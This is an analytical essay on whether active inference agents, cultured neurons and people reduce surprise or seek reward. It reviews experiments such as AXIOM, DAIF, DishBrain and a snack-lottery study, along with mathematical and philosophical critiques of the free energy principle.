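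AXIOM learned quickly, but these results aren't evidence that an agent can do without reward, because all three systems received the same rewards from the games. The information-gain term distinguishes AXIOM's objective from ordinary reward maximisation, and removing it raised the average score in eight of the ten games. Most of these increases are small compared with the variation between runs, though the increase in Drive is clear. The researchers explain that the term encourages the agent to visit informative states even when those states bring penalties.

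Without its information term, AXIOM is a planner that seeks reward, and in nine games it scores higher on average than both reinforcement learning systems. Its advantage therefore seems to come mainly from its model of objects. The information term may be more useful elsewhere. Sajid and colleagues cite work by Cullen and others in which active inference agents playing the video game Doom did better than the same agents without the term.

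The games also suit AXIOM's assumptions, because the researchers designed them around single-coloured objects that move smoothly and seldom interact. Turning off merging cut AXIOM's score in Gold from 190 to 45, so the details of the model matter a great deal. In some games, BBF and DreamerV3 did no better than chance within 10,000 steps, but they improved with more training. The researchers acknowledge that they engineered the agent's core assumptions by hand and have not used AXIOM on control tasks as complex as those usual in reinforcement learning. They published the code for the agent and the games, so other groups can test how far the results extend.

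### Active inference inside a reinforcement learner

In *Distributional Active Inference*, Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) worked with harder and more widely used tasks. They say that active inference has not so far brought major practical gains to the best reinforcement learning systems, and that earlier attempts mostly rediscovered familiar ways of encouraging exploration.

The DAIF algorithm builds on distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the whole range of returns it might get from an action. For example, the agent distinguishes a certain return of 5 from an even chance of 0 or 10, although both average 5. DAIF adds a compressed internal representation that groups similar situations. The agent learns the returns that follow from each group, so it doesn't have to predict the future state by state.

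DAIF takes all its preferences from an ordinary reward function. It converts the return from each future path into a preference for that path, as in the coffee and tea example, so maximising the average log preference again means maximising expected return.

Akgül and colleagues first tested the idea in a grid where the agent saw two coordinates but only one combination of them mattered for reaching the reward. As the distance to the reward increased, a distributional learner and a model-based learner stopped finding it, while DAIF kept finding it. When the coordinates could not be reduced in this way, DAIF did about as well as the distributional learner.

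They then used 19 simulated control tasks and ranked the algorithms in each run, with 1 as the best. The "same algorithm" column shows a version without the active inference component.

| Tasks | Number of tasks | DAIF, average rank by final return | Same algorithm without active inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft robots | 7 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Simulated bodies, such as a running dog | 7 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
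| Simulated bodies, controlled from images | 5 | 2.0 | 3.8 |

DAIF had the best average rank in all three groups and needed only about 12% more computing time than the version without active inference. Ranks don't show how large the differences between algorithms are, and Akgül and colleagues say that DAIF did about as well as the best existing methods in the tasks where it didn't improve on them. Still, comparing DAIF with the version without active inference is useful because it isolates the effect of adding active inference.

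It's less clear that the component should count as active inference. DAIF doesn't compute expected free energy and has no separate term for information. Its uncertainty about returns encourages exploration indirectly, and the researchers got better results by adding random noise to its actions than by including the entropy bonus that their theory calls for. DAIF gives some support to the claim that ideas from active inference can help engineers design better agents, but none to the claim that agents can do without reward.

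### Where the goals enter

The mountain car, SMiRL and Flappy Bird agents all behaved purposefully without a score from their environment, which is good support for the weakest sense of "no reward". Their designers had to influence the goal through the training, the choice of signal or the kind of environment instead. The less the designers specified, the more the agent's goal depended on accidents of its early experience, as happened with the hole-seekers.

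Only two of the agents come close to having no reward in their objective. The 2009 mountain car agent minimised its prediction errors and had no separate term for reaching the hilltop, though the desired distribution had shaped everything it learned to predict. The frozen lake agent ranked no outcome above any other, but its only goal was to gain information.

None of the experiments clearly shows an agent acting purposefully without a reward signal in the strongest sense, where nothing inside the agent computes a reward. The mountain car again comes closest, because it computed only how well its sensations matched its predictions. Whether that counts as a reward depends on whether a good match makes an outcome good for the agent. Friston and colleagues suggest it does, since they equate value with negative free energy.

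| Agent | Where the goal enters | Reward from the environment? | Reward in the objective? | Reward computed inside the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car (2009) | A training force built from a desired distribution | No | No separate term | Only if free energy counts |
| FrozenLake explorer | No goal except information | No: it sees a score but doesn't rank it | No | Only if information gain counts |
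| FrozenLake agents that learn preferences | Early experience and the counting rule | No: the score has no rank at first | Yes, once learned | Yes |
| SMiRL | Past observations and the choice of environment | No | Yes | Yes |
| Flappy Bird agents | The choice of signal and how the game records crashes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Later mountain cars | A cost function or goal state | No | Yes | Yes |
| FrozenLake agent with set preferences | Log preferences of 4 and −4 | Yes, as an observed score | Yes | Yes |
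| AXIOM | The game's rewards and a ranking of them | Yes, as an observation | Yes | Yes |
| DAIF | A reward function | Yes | Yes | Yes |

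## Do neurons and people reduce surprise or seek reward?

We can look up an artificial agent's objective in its code, but with living neurons and people, researchers have to find situations in which reducing surprise and seeking reward would lead to different behaviour. A dish of cultured neurons seems a good place to start, because experimenters can't reward it with food or drink.

### Pong in a dish

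*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether cultured neurons could learn a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. In the system, called DishBrain, each culture was a layer of about a million cortical cells, from mouse embryos or human stem cells, on a chip that could record from the cells and stimulate them.

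Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position. Its height relative to the paddle determined which electrode was active, and the pulses sped up from 4 to 40 a second as the ball came closer. Software counted the cells' spikes in two other regions every 10 milliseconds. The paddle moved up if one region was more active and down if the other was.

When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes pulsed together, 100 times a second for a tenth of a second. When it missed, random electrodes pulsed at random times for four seconds, at twice the voltage of the ball signal. After a four-second pause, the ball started again in a random direction. If the cells act to keep their input predictable, they should come to hit the ball and so avoid the random pulses.

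Kagan and colleagues compared the first 5 minutes of each 20-minute session with the remaining 15. Both mouse and human cultures made longer rallies in the later period. Rallies did not lengthen in the controls, which were a chip with no cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no input, and a simulated player that moved it at random.

The improvement had a *t* value of 6.15 over 101 sessions with mouse cells and 10.44 over 138 sessions with human cells. Dividing by the square root of the number of sessions gives standardised effects of about 0.6 and 0.9, conventionally medium and large. But the sessions came from only 20 cultures, and the reported *p* values suggest that the tests treated every session as independent, which would overstate the evidence.

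The human neuron cultures also began worse than the empty chips and the simulated player, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. They still finished with longer average rallies than every comparison group. Neither kind of culture reliably kept its improvement from one session to the next.

### Was it the unpredictability?

In a second experiment, Kagan and colleagues changed the feedback.

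| Condition | After a hit | After a miss | Did rallies get longer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Predictable burst | Random pulses, then a restart in a random direction | Yes |
| Silent | No burst | No stimulation for the same length of time, then a restart in a random direction | No |
| No feedback | No burst | The ball bounces off the wall and play continues | No |

By the end of the sessions, the Stimulus cultures had the longest rallies relative to their performance at rest, followed by the Silent cultures. So the cells needed feedback on what they did as well as information about the ball. Kagan and colleagues point out that a miss in the Silent condition also has an unpredictable result, because nobody can tell where the ball will go next. In their interpretation, the more unpredictable the consequence of a miss, the more the cells learn to avoid missing.

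But the Stimulus and Silent conditions differ in more than predictability. The Stimulus cultures also got strong pulses after a miss and a burst after a hit. None of the three conditions isolates unpredictability. An experimenter could do this by following each miss with the same number of pulses at the same voltage, but in a fixed pattern. If the cells learned equally well from that, unpredictability would not explain their learning.

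The recordings don't settle the question either. Kagan and colleagues used the entropy of the cells' firing as a stand-in for average surprisal. It rose after the random pulses, as they had predicted, but it rose more after silence, although the cells learned less from silence. Firing entropy also differs from surprisal, which depends on a generative model, and the experiment did not specify one for the cells. Kagan and colleagues call their results supportive but "not conclusive". They add that the fast burst after a hit might simply have stabilised the connections between cells, and the random pulses might have disrupted them.

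*Learning by Stimulation Avoidance* (2016) offers a rival explanation that doesn't involve prediction. It starts from spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a rule that researchers have found both in living brains and in cultures. Under this rule, a connection gets stronger if the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell, and weaker if it fires just after. If an output cell's firing switches off an external stimulus to an input cell, the input cell's last spike comes just before the output cell's. The connection between them strengthens, making the output cell more likely to fire when the stimulus returns. If the output cell's firing switches the stimulus on, the input cell fires just after it and the connection weakens. The network comes to do whatever stops the stimulation, though nothing in it represents what will happen next.

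*Neural Autopoiesis* (2020) reports this behaviour in cultures of real neurons. When avoiding a wall stopped the stimulation, the cells avoided it faster and faster. When stimulation came at random whatever they did, their reaction time didn't settle down. In *Predictive Coding as Stimulus Avoidance in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019), which simulated networks of up to 100 neurons, inhibitory neurons using only the timing rule learned to suppress an input that regularly followed a signal. So prediction may be one way a network avoids stimulation, rather than the aim that explains the avoidance.

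Stimulation avoidance doesn't fit DishBrain perfectly. In the Silent condition, a miss stopped all stimulation, so the theory predicts that the cells would learn to miss. Instead they ended with longer rallies than the cultures without feedback. Even in the Stimulus condition, a miss may have reduced the number of pulses. The random pulses came at 5 a second. If that was the total for all eight electrodes, about 20 pulses followed a miss in eight seconds, compared with at least 32 in eight seconds of ordinary play. The theory works here only if the voltage or timing of the pulses matters more than their number.

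### Later work with cultures and organoids

I found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that directly compares unpredictable feedback with an equally strong predictable kind.

In the closest experiment, Ash Robbins and colleagues connected mouse organoids, which are small pieces of lab-grown brain tissue, to a virtual cart with a pole standing on it. The organoid's activity pushed the cart left or right, and the task was to keep the pole upright. According to UC Santa Cruz (2026), the organoids succeeded 46% of the time with training signals that adapted to their results, and 4.5% with random signals.

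AZoLifeSciences' *Lab-Grown Brain Tissue Masters a Classic Computing Benchmark* (2026) reports that an organoid got a training signal only after the pole fell, and only if its average performance over the last five attempts was no better than over the previous 20. A reinforcement learning algorithm chose which neurons to stimulate. After a 45-minute rest, performance returned to its starting level.

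If unpredictable stimulation were enough to teach neurons, the random signals should have worked better than they did. This is weak evidence against the free energy account, because Robbins and colleagues did not design the signals to test it. The experiment also had a reward signal, but only the trainer's software used it, to learn which pulses led to longer balancing, and the tissue received only the pulses.

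*Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (Isomura, Kotani and colleagues, 2023) tested perception instead of action, and made more exact predictions. The researchers stimulated rat cortical neurons with mixtures of two hidden sources, a problem like telling apart two people talking at once. The neurons came to respond selectively to one source or the other. The changes in their connections lowered variational free energy, as predicted. Drugs that made the network more or less excitable disrupted the neurons' inference of the sources.

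A follow-up, *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025), found the same growing selectivity in 27 experiments. The spread of the neurons' responses also increased with Bayesian surprise, which measures how far an observation moves a Bayesian observer's beliefs. Bayesian surprise corresponds to the complexity term in free energy, not to surprisal.

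These experiments are better evidence about perception than DishBrain is about action, because the researchers could compare the neurons with a specified model. But the neurons couldn't change their input, so the experiments can't show that neurons act to make predictions come true. Someone who thinks brains seek reward can also accept that brains infer the causes of their input.

### The argument about sentience

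Much of the published criticism of DishBrain was about its language. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023), Balci, Ben Hamed and 28 others challenged the claim that a layer of cultured neurons can "display intelligent and sentient behavior". Fierce Biotech's *Neuron, meet silicon* reports that critics also objected to "goal-directed" and that the letter called such terms misleading.

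Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had used "sentience" in a technical sense. The original paper defined it as being "responsive to sensory impressions", which does not require feeling. They denied overselling the work, but acknowledged that their introduction had left out earlier studies the critics identified, and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

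A definition this broad makes the claim of sentience easy to defend but not very informative, since readers will naturally take the word to mean more. The objection to "goal-directed" matters more for self-evidencing. The cells changed their activity in response to feedback, but they could do this without representing a goal. In the original paper, Kagan and colleagues describe the goal as "externally defined", and they chose to deliver random pulses after a miss. If they had delivered those pulses after a hit instead, the same theory would have predicted that the cells would learn to miss.

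### One snack or four

Researchers can test whether people prefer unpredictable outcomes, the preference that separated the two theories in the café drinks machine example. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, tested 20 students who had not eaten for at least three and a half hours. Each student rated 18 snacks, and the researchers kept six from the middle of the ranking.

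In each of 300 trials, the student chose between two lotteries, each containing one to four different snacks, all equally likely. At the end, the student won a snack from one of the lotteries they had chosen. In half the trials, the lotteries had a similar average appeal but different numbers of snacks. Expected utility theory implies that people should be nearly indifferent in these trials. An agent that minimises the divergence from its preferences should pick the lottery with more snacks, because that lottery's outcome has higher entropy.

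The students did tend to choose more snacks. The estimated effect of entropy was positive for 16 of the 20, though three students clearly preferred fewer. In the trials where only the surprise model predicted a clear choice, 75% of choices matched its prediction.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues scored both models on how well each fitted the choices, with a penalty for extra parameters. Scores closer to zero are better.

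| Model | Precision estimated for each person | Same precision for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise minimisation | −4,680 | −5,171 |
| Expected utility | −4,957 | −5,167 |

When precision could differ between students, the surprise model won by 276 points and did better for 15 of the 20 students. One student contributed 182 of those points, but a group comparison less sensitive to outliers also favoured the surprise model. Its advantage disappeared when every student had the same precision.

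We can see why by writing out the surprise model. If a lottery has *n* equally likely snacks, its entropy is ln *n*, and the probability of choosing it is proportional to:

exp(γ[ln *n* + average preference]) = *n*^γ × exp(γ × average preference)

Here γ is the precision, which sets how consistently the student follows their preferences. In the utility model, changing γ has the same effect as rescaling all the preferences. In the surprise model, γ also sets how much the student likes variety. If four snacks have the same average appeal as one, the student favours the four by 16 to 1 when γ is 2, and by 256 to 1 when γ is 4. The version with the same precision for everyone fixed γ at 4, so it gave every student the 256 to 1 preference for variety.

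The formula also shows that a reward model with a variety bonus would fit as well. The surprise model is such a model, with γ as the weight on the bonus, apart from the limits the researchers put on the parameters. Allowing that weight to be zero or negative as well adds no parameters and lets the model also describe people who dislike variety. The five students for whom the utility model did better had the lowest estimated effects of entropy.

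Schwartenbeck and colleagues concede that a utility model could include such a bonus, but argue that theirs follows from the theory, whereas an economist would have to add one to fit the data. This is a fair point, since they predicted the direction of the effect. But their theory requires everyone to like variety, so they need to explain why three of the students clearly didn't.

It's also unclear why the others liked it. Schwartenbeck and colleagues describe the preference as keeping one's options open, but a student who picked a lottery of four snacks couldn't choose among them later. In a control experiment with 19 people, coloured squares replaced the snacks, and people still preferred options with more colours. Appetite therefore can't be the only explanation, but people in both experiments may simply have liked seeing more items on the screen.

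Because all outcomes in a lottery were equally likely, more items always meant more entropy. Uneven lotteries would separate the effect of entropy from the effect of the number of items. Four snacks with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.94, compared with 1.39 for four equally likely snacks. If the average appeal is the same, a person who likes entropy should prefer the even lottery, and a person who only likes seeing more items should have no preference.

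Later models of human choice combine surprise with reward. In Sumiya and Katahira's *Surprise Acts as a Reducer of Outcome Value in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an outcome is worth less the more it surprises the person, so people avoid options whose results often surprise them. This effect is almost the opposite of a variety bonus, but it fits easily into a reward model. *Surprise-minimization as a solution to the structural credit assignment problem* uses surprise to explain how people who make two decisions at once work out which decision led to which result. It compares its model with four that lack this mechanism, which tests whether people make the inference but doesn't test whether they want reward.

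### What dopamine signals

Dopamine neurons offer more direct evidence, because researchers can compare their activity with the quantities each theory requires. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* sets out the standard account, in which dopamine carries a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Suppose a cue leads an animal to expect 5 drops of juice and it gets 8. The error is +3, and with a learning rate of 0.1, the animal will expect 5.3 drops next time. If it gets nothing instead, the error is −5 and its expectation falls to 4.5.

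*Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* tested this account with two gambles that both paid 0.65 ml on average. One paid 0.5 or 0.8 ml, and the other paid 0.1 or 1.2 ml. The animals' choices implied that the second gamble had the higher expected utility. A simulated learner given the recorded dopamine responses also learned a higher value for the second gamble, so the responses contained the kind of information a reward learner would need.

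Friston and others have proposed an active inference account in which dopamine instead encodes precision, the γ of the snack experiment. On this account, a cue for juice makes the animal more confident that its plan will bring about what it prefers, so precision and dopamine both rise. If the juice doesn't come, both fall. The two accounts therefore predict much the same bursts and dips. Active inference can also account for the results with gambles, because utilities can be written as log preferences.

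The accounts differ more in what dopamine does. If it signals precision, a rise should make an animal's present choices more consistent, whereas if it is a teaching signal, it should change what the animal does later. The snack experiment couldn't test this, because each choice was a single step and precision could not change.

The philosophers Matteo Colombo and Cory Wright argued in 2017 that dopamine is a poor example for the claim that free energy unifies the study of the brain. They reviewed three hypotheses: that dopamine underlies pleasure, that it makes things attractive enough to pursue, and that it signals errors in predicted reward. They concluded that the evidence supported using several explanations together. This means that finding a role for precision would not make the other explanations unnecessary, though it doesn't refute the precision account.

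More recent experiments show that dopamine signals more than errors in predicting reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another. Dopamine release tracked errors in predicting these cues and, later, errors in predicting reward. This result doesn't favour active inference over every reward-based theory, because an agent that plans for reward also has to learn which events follow which. An error in predicting a cue is also different from confidence in a plan.

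Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a signal that looks closer to self-evidencing, because it leads mice to expect of themselves what they have already done. The mice learned to respond differently to different sounds. In the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, dopamine signalled how far a mouse's action differed from the one it was likely to take in that situation. Suppose a mouse goes left after a certain sound with probability 0.6. When it goes left, the error is 0.4, and a learning rate of 0.1 raises the probability to 0.64, whether or not the mouse gets a reward.

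By manipulating this signal, Greenstreet and colleagues showed that it helps the mice learn, which is easier to explain if dopamine is a teaching signal than if it only reflects present confidence. But their modelling and experiments indicated that the signal alone can't support learning from reward. A mouse with only this signal could keep repeating an action that brought it no food. In the mice, reward prediction errors in another part of the striatum first make the rewarded action more common, and action prediction errors then turn it into a habit.

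## Is self-evidencing a discovery or a way of describing agents?

Hohwy and Friston's current argument for self-evidencing doesn't depend on any mechanism in the brain. They argue that anything that persists as a distinct thing must look as if it gathers evidence for a model of its world. Recordings of dopamine therefore can't count against this version of self-evidencing, though they can count against a particular theory of what dopamine does.

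### The argument from existence

*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) sets out the argument briefly. It addresses what things must do if they exist, whereas many theories in biology address what things must do in order to exist.

The first step is that a lasting thing keeps returning to a limited set of states. The share of time it spends in each state gives a long-run density *p*(*x*), which stays the same over time. Surprisal here is −ln *p*(*x*), so it is low for the states the thing is often in.

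Random disturbances keep pushing the thing around, so if the density stays fixed, something must keep pulling it back. Leaving out a correction term, Friston and colleagues write its average motion as:

rate of change = −Γ∇*S*(*x*) + *Q*∇*S*(*x*)

Here *S* is surprisal, ∇*S* is its slope and Γ is the strength of the disturbances. The first term moves the thing towards less surprising states. The second moves it around a loop of equally surprising states, as in a heartbeat or a daily rhythm.

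A cooling mug of coffee fits this equation. Suppose its temperature eventually fluctuates around 20 °C with a standard deviation of half a degree. At 60 °C, the slope of surprisal is 40/0.25, or 160 nats per degree. If Γ is 0.025, the coffee cools by 0.025 × 160 = 4 degrees a minute. The ordinary law of cooling gives the same rate if the coffee loses a tenth of its difference from 20 °C each minute. So we can describe cooling as a reduction in surprisal, even though the coffee has no preference for being cold.

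The second step separates the thing from its surroundings with a Markov blanket, a set of states that makes inside and outside statistically independent once we know the blanket's state. The walls of a heated hut are a Markov blanket if, once we know their temperature, also knowing the temperature outdoors would not help us predict the temperature indoors. Friston and colleagues divide the blanket into sensory states, which the inside does not influence directly, and active states, which the outside does not influence directly. In their example of a cell, the surface of the membrane is sensory and the protein filaments beneath it are active.

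The third step connects inside and outside. Suppose when the walls are at 15 °C, the most likely temperature is 18 °C indoors and 12 °C outdoors, and when they are at 10 °C, it is 14 °C indoors and 6 °C outdoors. If the relation is linear, we can multiply the most likely indoor temperature by 1.5 and subtract 15 to get the most likely outdoor temperature. Friston and colleagues use this kind of mapping to define a "belief" about the outside. The belief's parameter is the most likely internal state, and the belief is stipulated to equal the actual probability of the external states given the sensory ones. The divergence between the two is then zero, so free energy equals surprisal, and anything that moves towards lower surprisal also lowers its free energy. Approximate Bayesian inference lowers free energy too, so the inside looks as if it is inferring the outside.

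| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The thing has a fixed long-run density of states | Assumption |
| It tends towards states with low surprisal | Mathematics, given the density |
| A Markov blanket separates inside from outside | Definition of a "thing" |
| The most likely internal state corresponds to a distribution over external states | Mathematics, if the mapping exists |
| That distribution is the thing's belief | Interpretation |
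| Internal and active states lower free energy | Mathematics under further conditions, which critics dispute |
| The thing gathers evidence for its model | Interpretation |

The "model" in the last row is the long-run density, so whatever a thing usually does counts as what it expects. But what an agent usually does is a poor guide to what it wants. The chess player usually loses, so losing has low surprisal under her long-run density. She tries to win because of her preferred distribution, *C*, which does not follow from the argument from existence.

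### What its defenders claim

Friston and colleagues call the principle "(almost) tautological" and agree that nobody could falsify it as a mathematical statement. They compare it with the principle of least action in physics, which can be used to predict a thrown ball's path only once a physicist adds the ball's mass and the force of gravity. Similarly, a researcher has to specify a generative model to predict what an agent does, and Friston and colleagues say that committing to one amounts to a specific, falsifiable theory.

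Hohwy treats self-evidencing as a priori and leaves empirical testing to what he calls process theories, which describe how particular brains, bodies or machines work. He says that whether the principle applies to a system depends on how one describes the system, and that his case is only as strong as each step of the a priori argument.

Hohwy also thinks the principle is informative because it explains how an agent can perceive and act without anyone giving it the right answers, which every agent must be able to do. The agent can compute its free energy from its own model and observations. He thinks a theory that doesn't conform to self-evidencing leaves this ability to do without a teacher unexplained. But an animal that inherited a way of scoring its blood sugar could also learn without a teacher. Hohwy could describe that animal as self-evidencing too, but then the need to do without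 a teacher wouldn't rule out reward-based explanations.

In "The Physics of 'As If'", Friston answers the worry that the inference reading is a convenient simplification, like the physicist's joke about a spherical cow. An astronomer can treat the moon as a sphere and describe its path exactly, while someone planning a landing needs to know where the craters are. Friston says that neuronal dynamics can likewise be described exactly as inference at a suitable scale, that of populations of neurons. *Response to Karl Friston*, on the same philosophy blog, compares the principle instead to Galileo's law of equal heights, which holds in an idealised model, and adds that this is no discredit to it. (The law is that a ball rolling down one slope climbs the next to the height it started from, which would happen only without friction.)

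An idealisation can be useful even if no brain satisfies its assumptions, but an exact description requires some brain to satisfy them. Testing an exact description therefore requires measuring whether populations of neurons have the density and boundary that the theorem assumes, although the theorem itself doesn't depend on measurement.

### Does the mathematics work?

Lancelot Da Costa has worked on the mathematics with Friston. In *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), he writes that he realised during a master's year working with Friston that the principle was "a physicist's intuition" that did not yet have rigorous foundations, although Friston and others had made considerable progress towards them.

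In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) examined a version of the principle that Friston published in 2013. They found two definitions of a Markov blanket in the literature. Under the first, inside and outside influence each other only through the boundary. Under the second, inside and outside are statistically independent once we know the boundary's present state. They proved that neither definition implies the other. In one of their examples, inside and outside never influence each other directly, but by their figures the two are still correlated at about 0.15 when we hold the boundary fixed.

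In the hut, for example, we can't work out from the walls' present temperature what it was an hour ago, but that earlier temperature may still affect the air on both sides. Indoor and outdoor temperatures can therefore remain correlated even after we account for the walls' present temperature, although all the heat passes through the walls.

Biehl and colleagues also found counterexamples to the step from dynamics to inference. Friston had argued that the divergence between the internal states' belief and the true distribution has zero slope, and concluded that the divergence itself must be zero. This doesn't follow, since a plateau 500 metres above sea level also has zero slope. In some of the counterexamples, the belief can be arbitrarily far from the true distribution.

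Later versions avoid this problem by tying the belief to the most likely internal state instead of the actual one. Biehl and colleagues exempt these versions from their technical critique but ask whether the inside can then be said to hold the belief. We worked out the most likely indoor temperature from the temperature of the walls, so the walls already contained all the information we used. The actual air might be warmer because somebody has just lit the stove, but we would learn nothing more about the weather by measuring it.

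Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021), in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, replied that these observations concern an early formulation. They used the observations to discuss the circulating part of the motion and the difference between exact and approximate inference. The 2022 version defines "sparse coupling" so that states that don't directly influence each other also have no circulating flow between them, and independence then follows. This repair is legitimate, but it doesn't establish how many real systems meet the definition.

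In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) studied the simplest systems that could satisfy the principle, with linear dynamics, weak connections and random noise. Even in these systems, the required conditions held only for a narrow range of connections. Influences between neighbouring parts had to be symmetric, whereas living things depend on asymmetric exchanges with their surroundings. Biehl and colleagues had already found that if the circulating flows vanish, as some versions of the principle require, sensory states can't influence internal states directly, so the eyes, for example, could affect the brain only through the muscles.

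Aguilera and colleagues' second objection applies even when the conditions hold. The argument treats the average rate of change as if it were the rate of change of the average. To see the difference, suppose an external state *y* and a boundary state *b* change as follows, with equally strong noise added to both:

rate of change of *y* = −*y* + 2*b*

rate of change of *b* = −*y* − *b*

Without noise, this system spirals towards zero. With noise, the average value of *y* when *b* is 1 is 0.2. The average rate of change of *y* at that point is −0.2 + 2 = 1.8, so *y* seems to be moving away from zero. But *b* is falling at an average rate of 1.2, and the most likely *y* is always 0.2 times *b*, so the most likely *y* falls at a rate of 0.24. The average flow therefore gives the wrong direction. Aguilera and colleagues give a two-variable example with the same reversal, and conclude that the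 free energy gradient is mostly uninformative about how such systems behave.

In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) acknowledge that Aguilera and colleagues identified an ambiguity in earlier papers, but say that Aguilera and colleagues misinterpret surprisal and free energy, especially the slopes and minima of these quantities. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) concedes more, accepting that Aguilera and colleagues' derivations are largely correct. He says that formulating the principle in terms of states is inappropriate for certain simple systems, and conjectures that formulating it in terms of whole paths would restore its explanatory power.

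The path version does solve the problem of the hut. Given the initial conditions and the full history of the walls' temperature, the indoor and outdoor histories are independent. Friston and colleagues derive this from the absence of direct influence between inside and outside, without needing a fixed probability density. The path version also suits things that grow and age, which have no fixed density over a lifetime.

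But the surprisal of a path measures how far it departs from the course the system would take without random disturbances, so the least surprising path is that course itself. For hot coffee, it is to cool. This approach is mathematically safer, but it tells us less about purpose, since we have to know how something behaves before we can say what it "expects" to do.

None of these objections affects programs that engineers build to minimise free energy. As Biehl and colleagues point out, the objections are only to the claim that such agents must emerge in any system with a Markov blanket.

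### Is the boundary really there?

Markov blankets come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on networks of probabilities, where a variable's blanket is the set of variables one needs to know to predict it. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues distinguish this statistical tool from the physical boundary between an agent and its world. They object that writers on the free energy principle move from the first to the second without the argument this requires.

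A Markov blanket need not be a physical boundary. Once we know both parents' genes, knowing the grandparents' genes doesn't help us predict which genes a child inherited, so the parents are a Markov blanket between the child and the grandparents. Which variables form a blanket also depends on what we include in the model. If the hut has a window, sunlight can warm the air indoors without first warming the walls, so the walls alone no longer separate inside from outside.

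Friston (2019), in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, had already accepted that there are many boundaries. He describes a planet, a city, a commuter's brain and a single cell as things with blankets, made up of smaller things with blankets of their own. He gives no scale priority except the one that matters for the thing in question. This is reasonable for a general physics of things, but less helpful to Hohwy, who wants the boundary to show that a mind is shut in behind its senses, in "profound epistemic solitude". If boundaries exist at every scale, he needs a further reason to place the mind behind the sensory boundary rather than behind a neuron's membrane or a city's walls.

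Hohwy says that the published commentaries on Bruineberg and colleagues' paper, including one he co-wrote, answer its criticism. He also thinks that self-evidencing, understood as a method rather than a hypothesis, is well equipped to answer it. A method doesn't have to find one true boundary, though this one doesn't support the conclusion that our minds are solitary.

### Describing survival and explaining it

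The philosopher Daniel Williams makes a broader objection in *Is the Brain an Organ for Free Energy Minimisation?* (2022). He separates a descriptive principle, that we can describe any self-organising system as minimising free energy, from an explanatory one, that such systems survive because they minimise it. The descriptive principle may well hold for everything that exists, but it has no important implications for how the brain works. The explanatory principle would have such implications, but nothing shows that every existing thing must satisfy it. Williams argues that the free energy principle seems both necessary and informative only because people conflate the two.

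Hohwy answers by distinguishing the principle from process theories. This avoids the slide, but mostly by accepting Williams's point. If a process theory must be supported by experiments, the principle can't make it any more certain. A neuroscientist who says that the brain must use prediction errors because everything that exists minimises free energy still makes the mistake Williams describes.

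Kathryn Nave, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the framework's starting point. According to New Books Network's page on her book *A Drive to Survive* (2025), she argues that the framework treats purpose as staying stable when something from outside disturbs the system, as a guided missile does. But organisms are inherently unstable and have to keep producing themselves through metabolism. A bacterium, unlike a rock, has to keep taking in energy or it falls apart.

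Defenders can reply that the path version doesn't require stability, so it can describe a bacterium that rebuilds its membrane as easily as a rock that does nothing. This answers the claim that the mathematics can't apply to organisms, but not the claim that it leaves out what is special about them. A description that covers both cases can't by itself explain why only the bacterium has to work to survive. A process theory could add the chemistry, but then the chemistry would explain the difference. The disagreement is still open. PhilEvents' announcement of an *ISPSM Double book symposium* (2026) presented Nave's and Hohwy's books as opposite answers to whether the principle can show what sort of beings we are.

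### The complete class theorem

Self-evidencing would be hard to refute by watching what agents do, even if every technical and philosophical objection to it failed. The reason is the complete class theorem, a result in statistics that Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s.

A decision rule assigns an action to each possible observation, and a loss measures how bad each outcome is. A rule is admissible if no other rule has an average loss at least as low in every state of the world and lower in at least one. Wald showed that, under technical conditions, every admissible rule is the best rule for some prior over the states of the world, or a limit of such rules.

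Suppose the sky is grey on 80% of mornings before rain and on 30% of mornings before a dry day. Getting wet without an umbrella has a loss of 10, and carrying one on a dry day has a loss of 2. There are four possible rules:

| Rule | Average loss if it rains | Average loss if it stays dry | Best rule if the prior chance of rain is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 0 | 2 | Above 41% |
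| Take it if the sky is grey | 2 | 0.6 | Between 7% and 41% |
| Never take it | 10 | 0 | Below 7% |
| Take it if the sky is blue | 8 | 1.4 | None |

The last rule is inadmissible because taking the umbrella under a grey sky is better whether it rains or not. Each of the other rules is the best one under some prior, whether or not the person following it holds that prior. A man who always carries an umbrella may do so only because he never takes it out of his bag, but we can still describe him as believing that rain is quite likely.

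The theorem includes limits because some sensible rules don't match any single prior. In the earlier temperature example, the agent averaged its expectation of 37 °C with a sensor reading of 35 °C. To report the reading unchanged, the agent would need an expectation with zero precision, which no probability distribution has. But a precision of 0.1 gives an estimate of 35.18 °C, and 0.01 gives 35.02 °C, so we can get as close to this rule as we like by lowering the precision.

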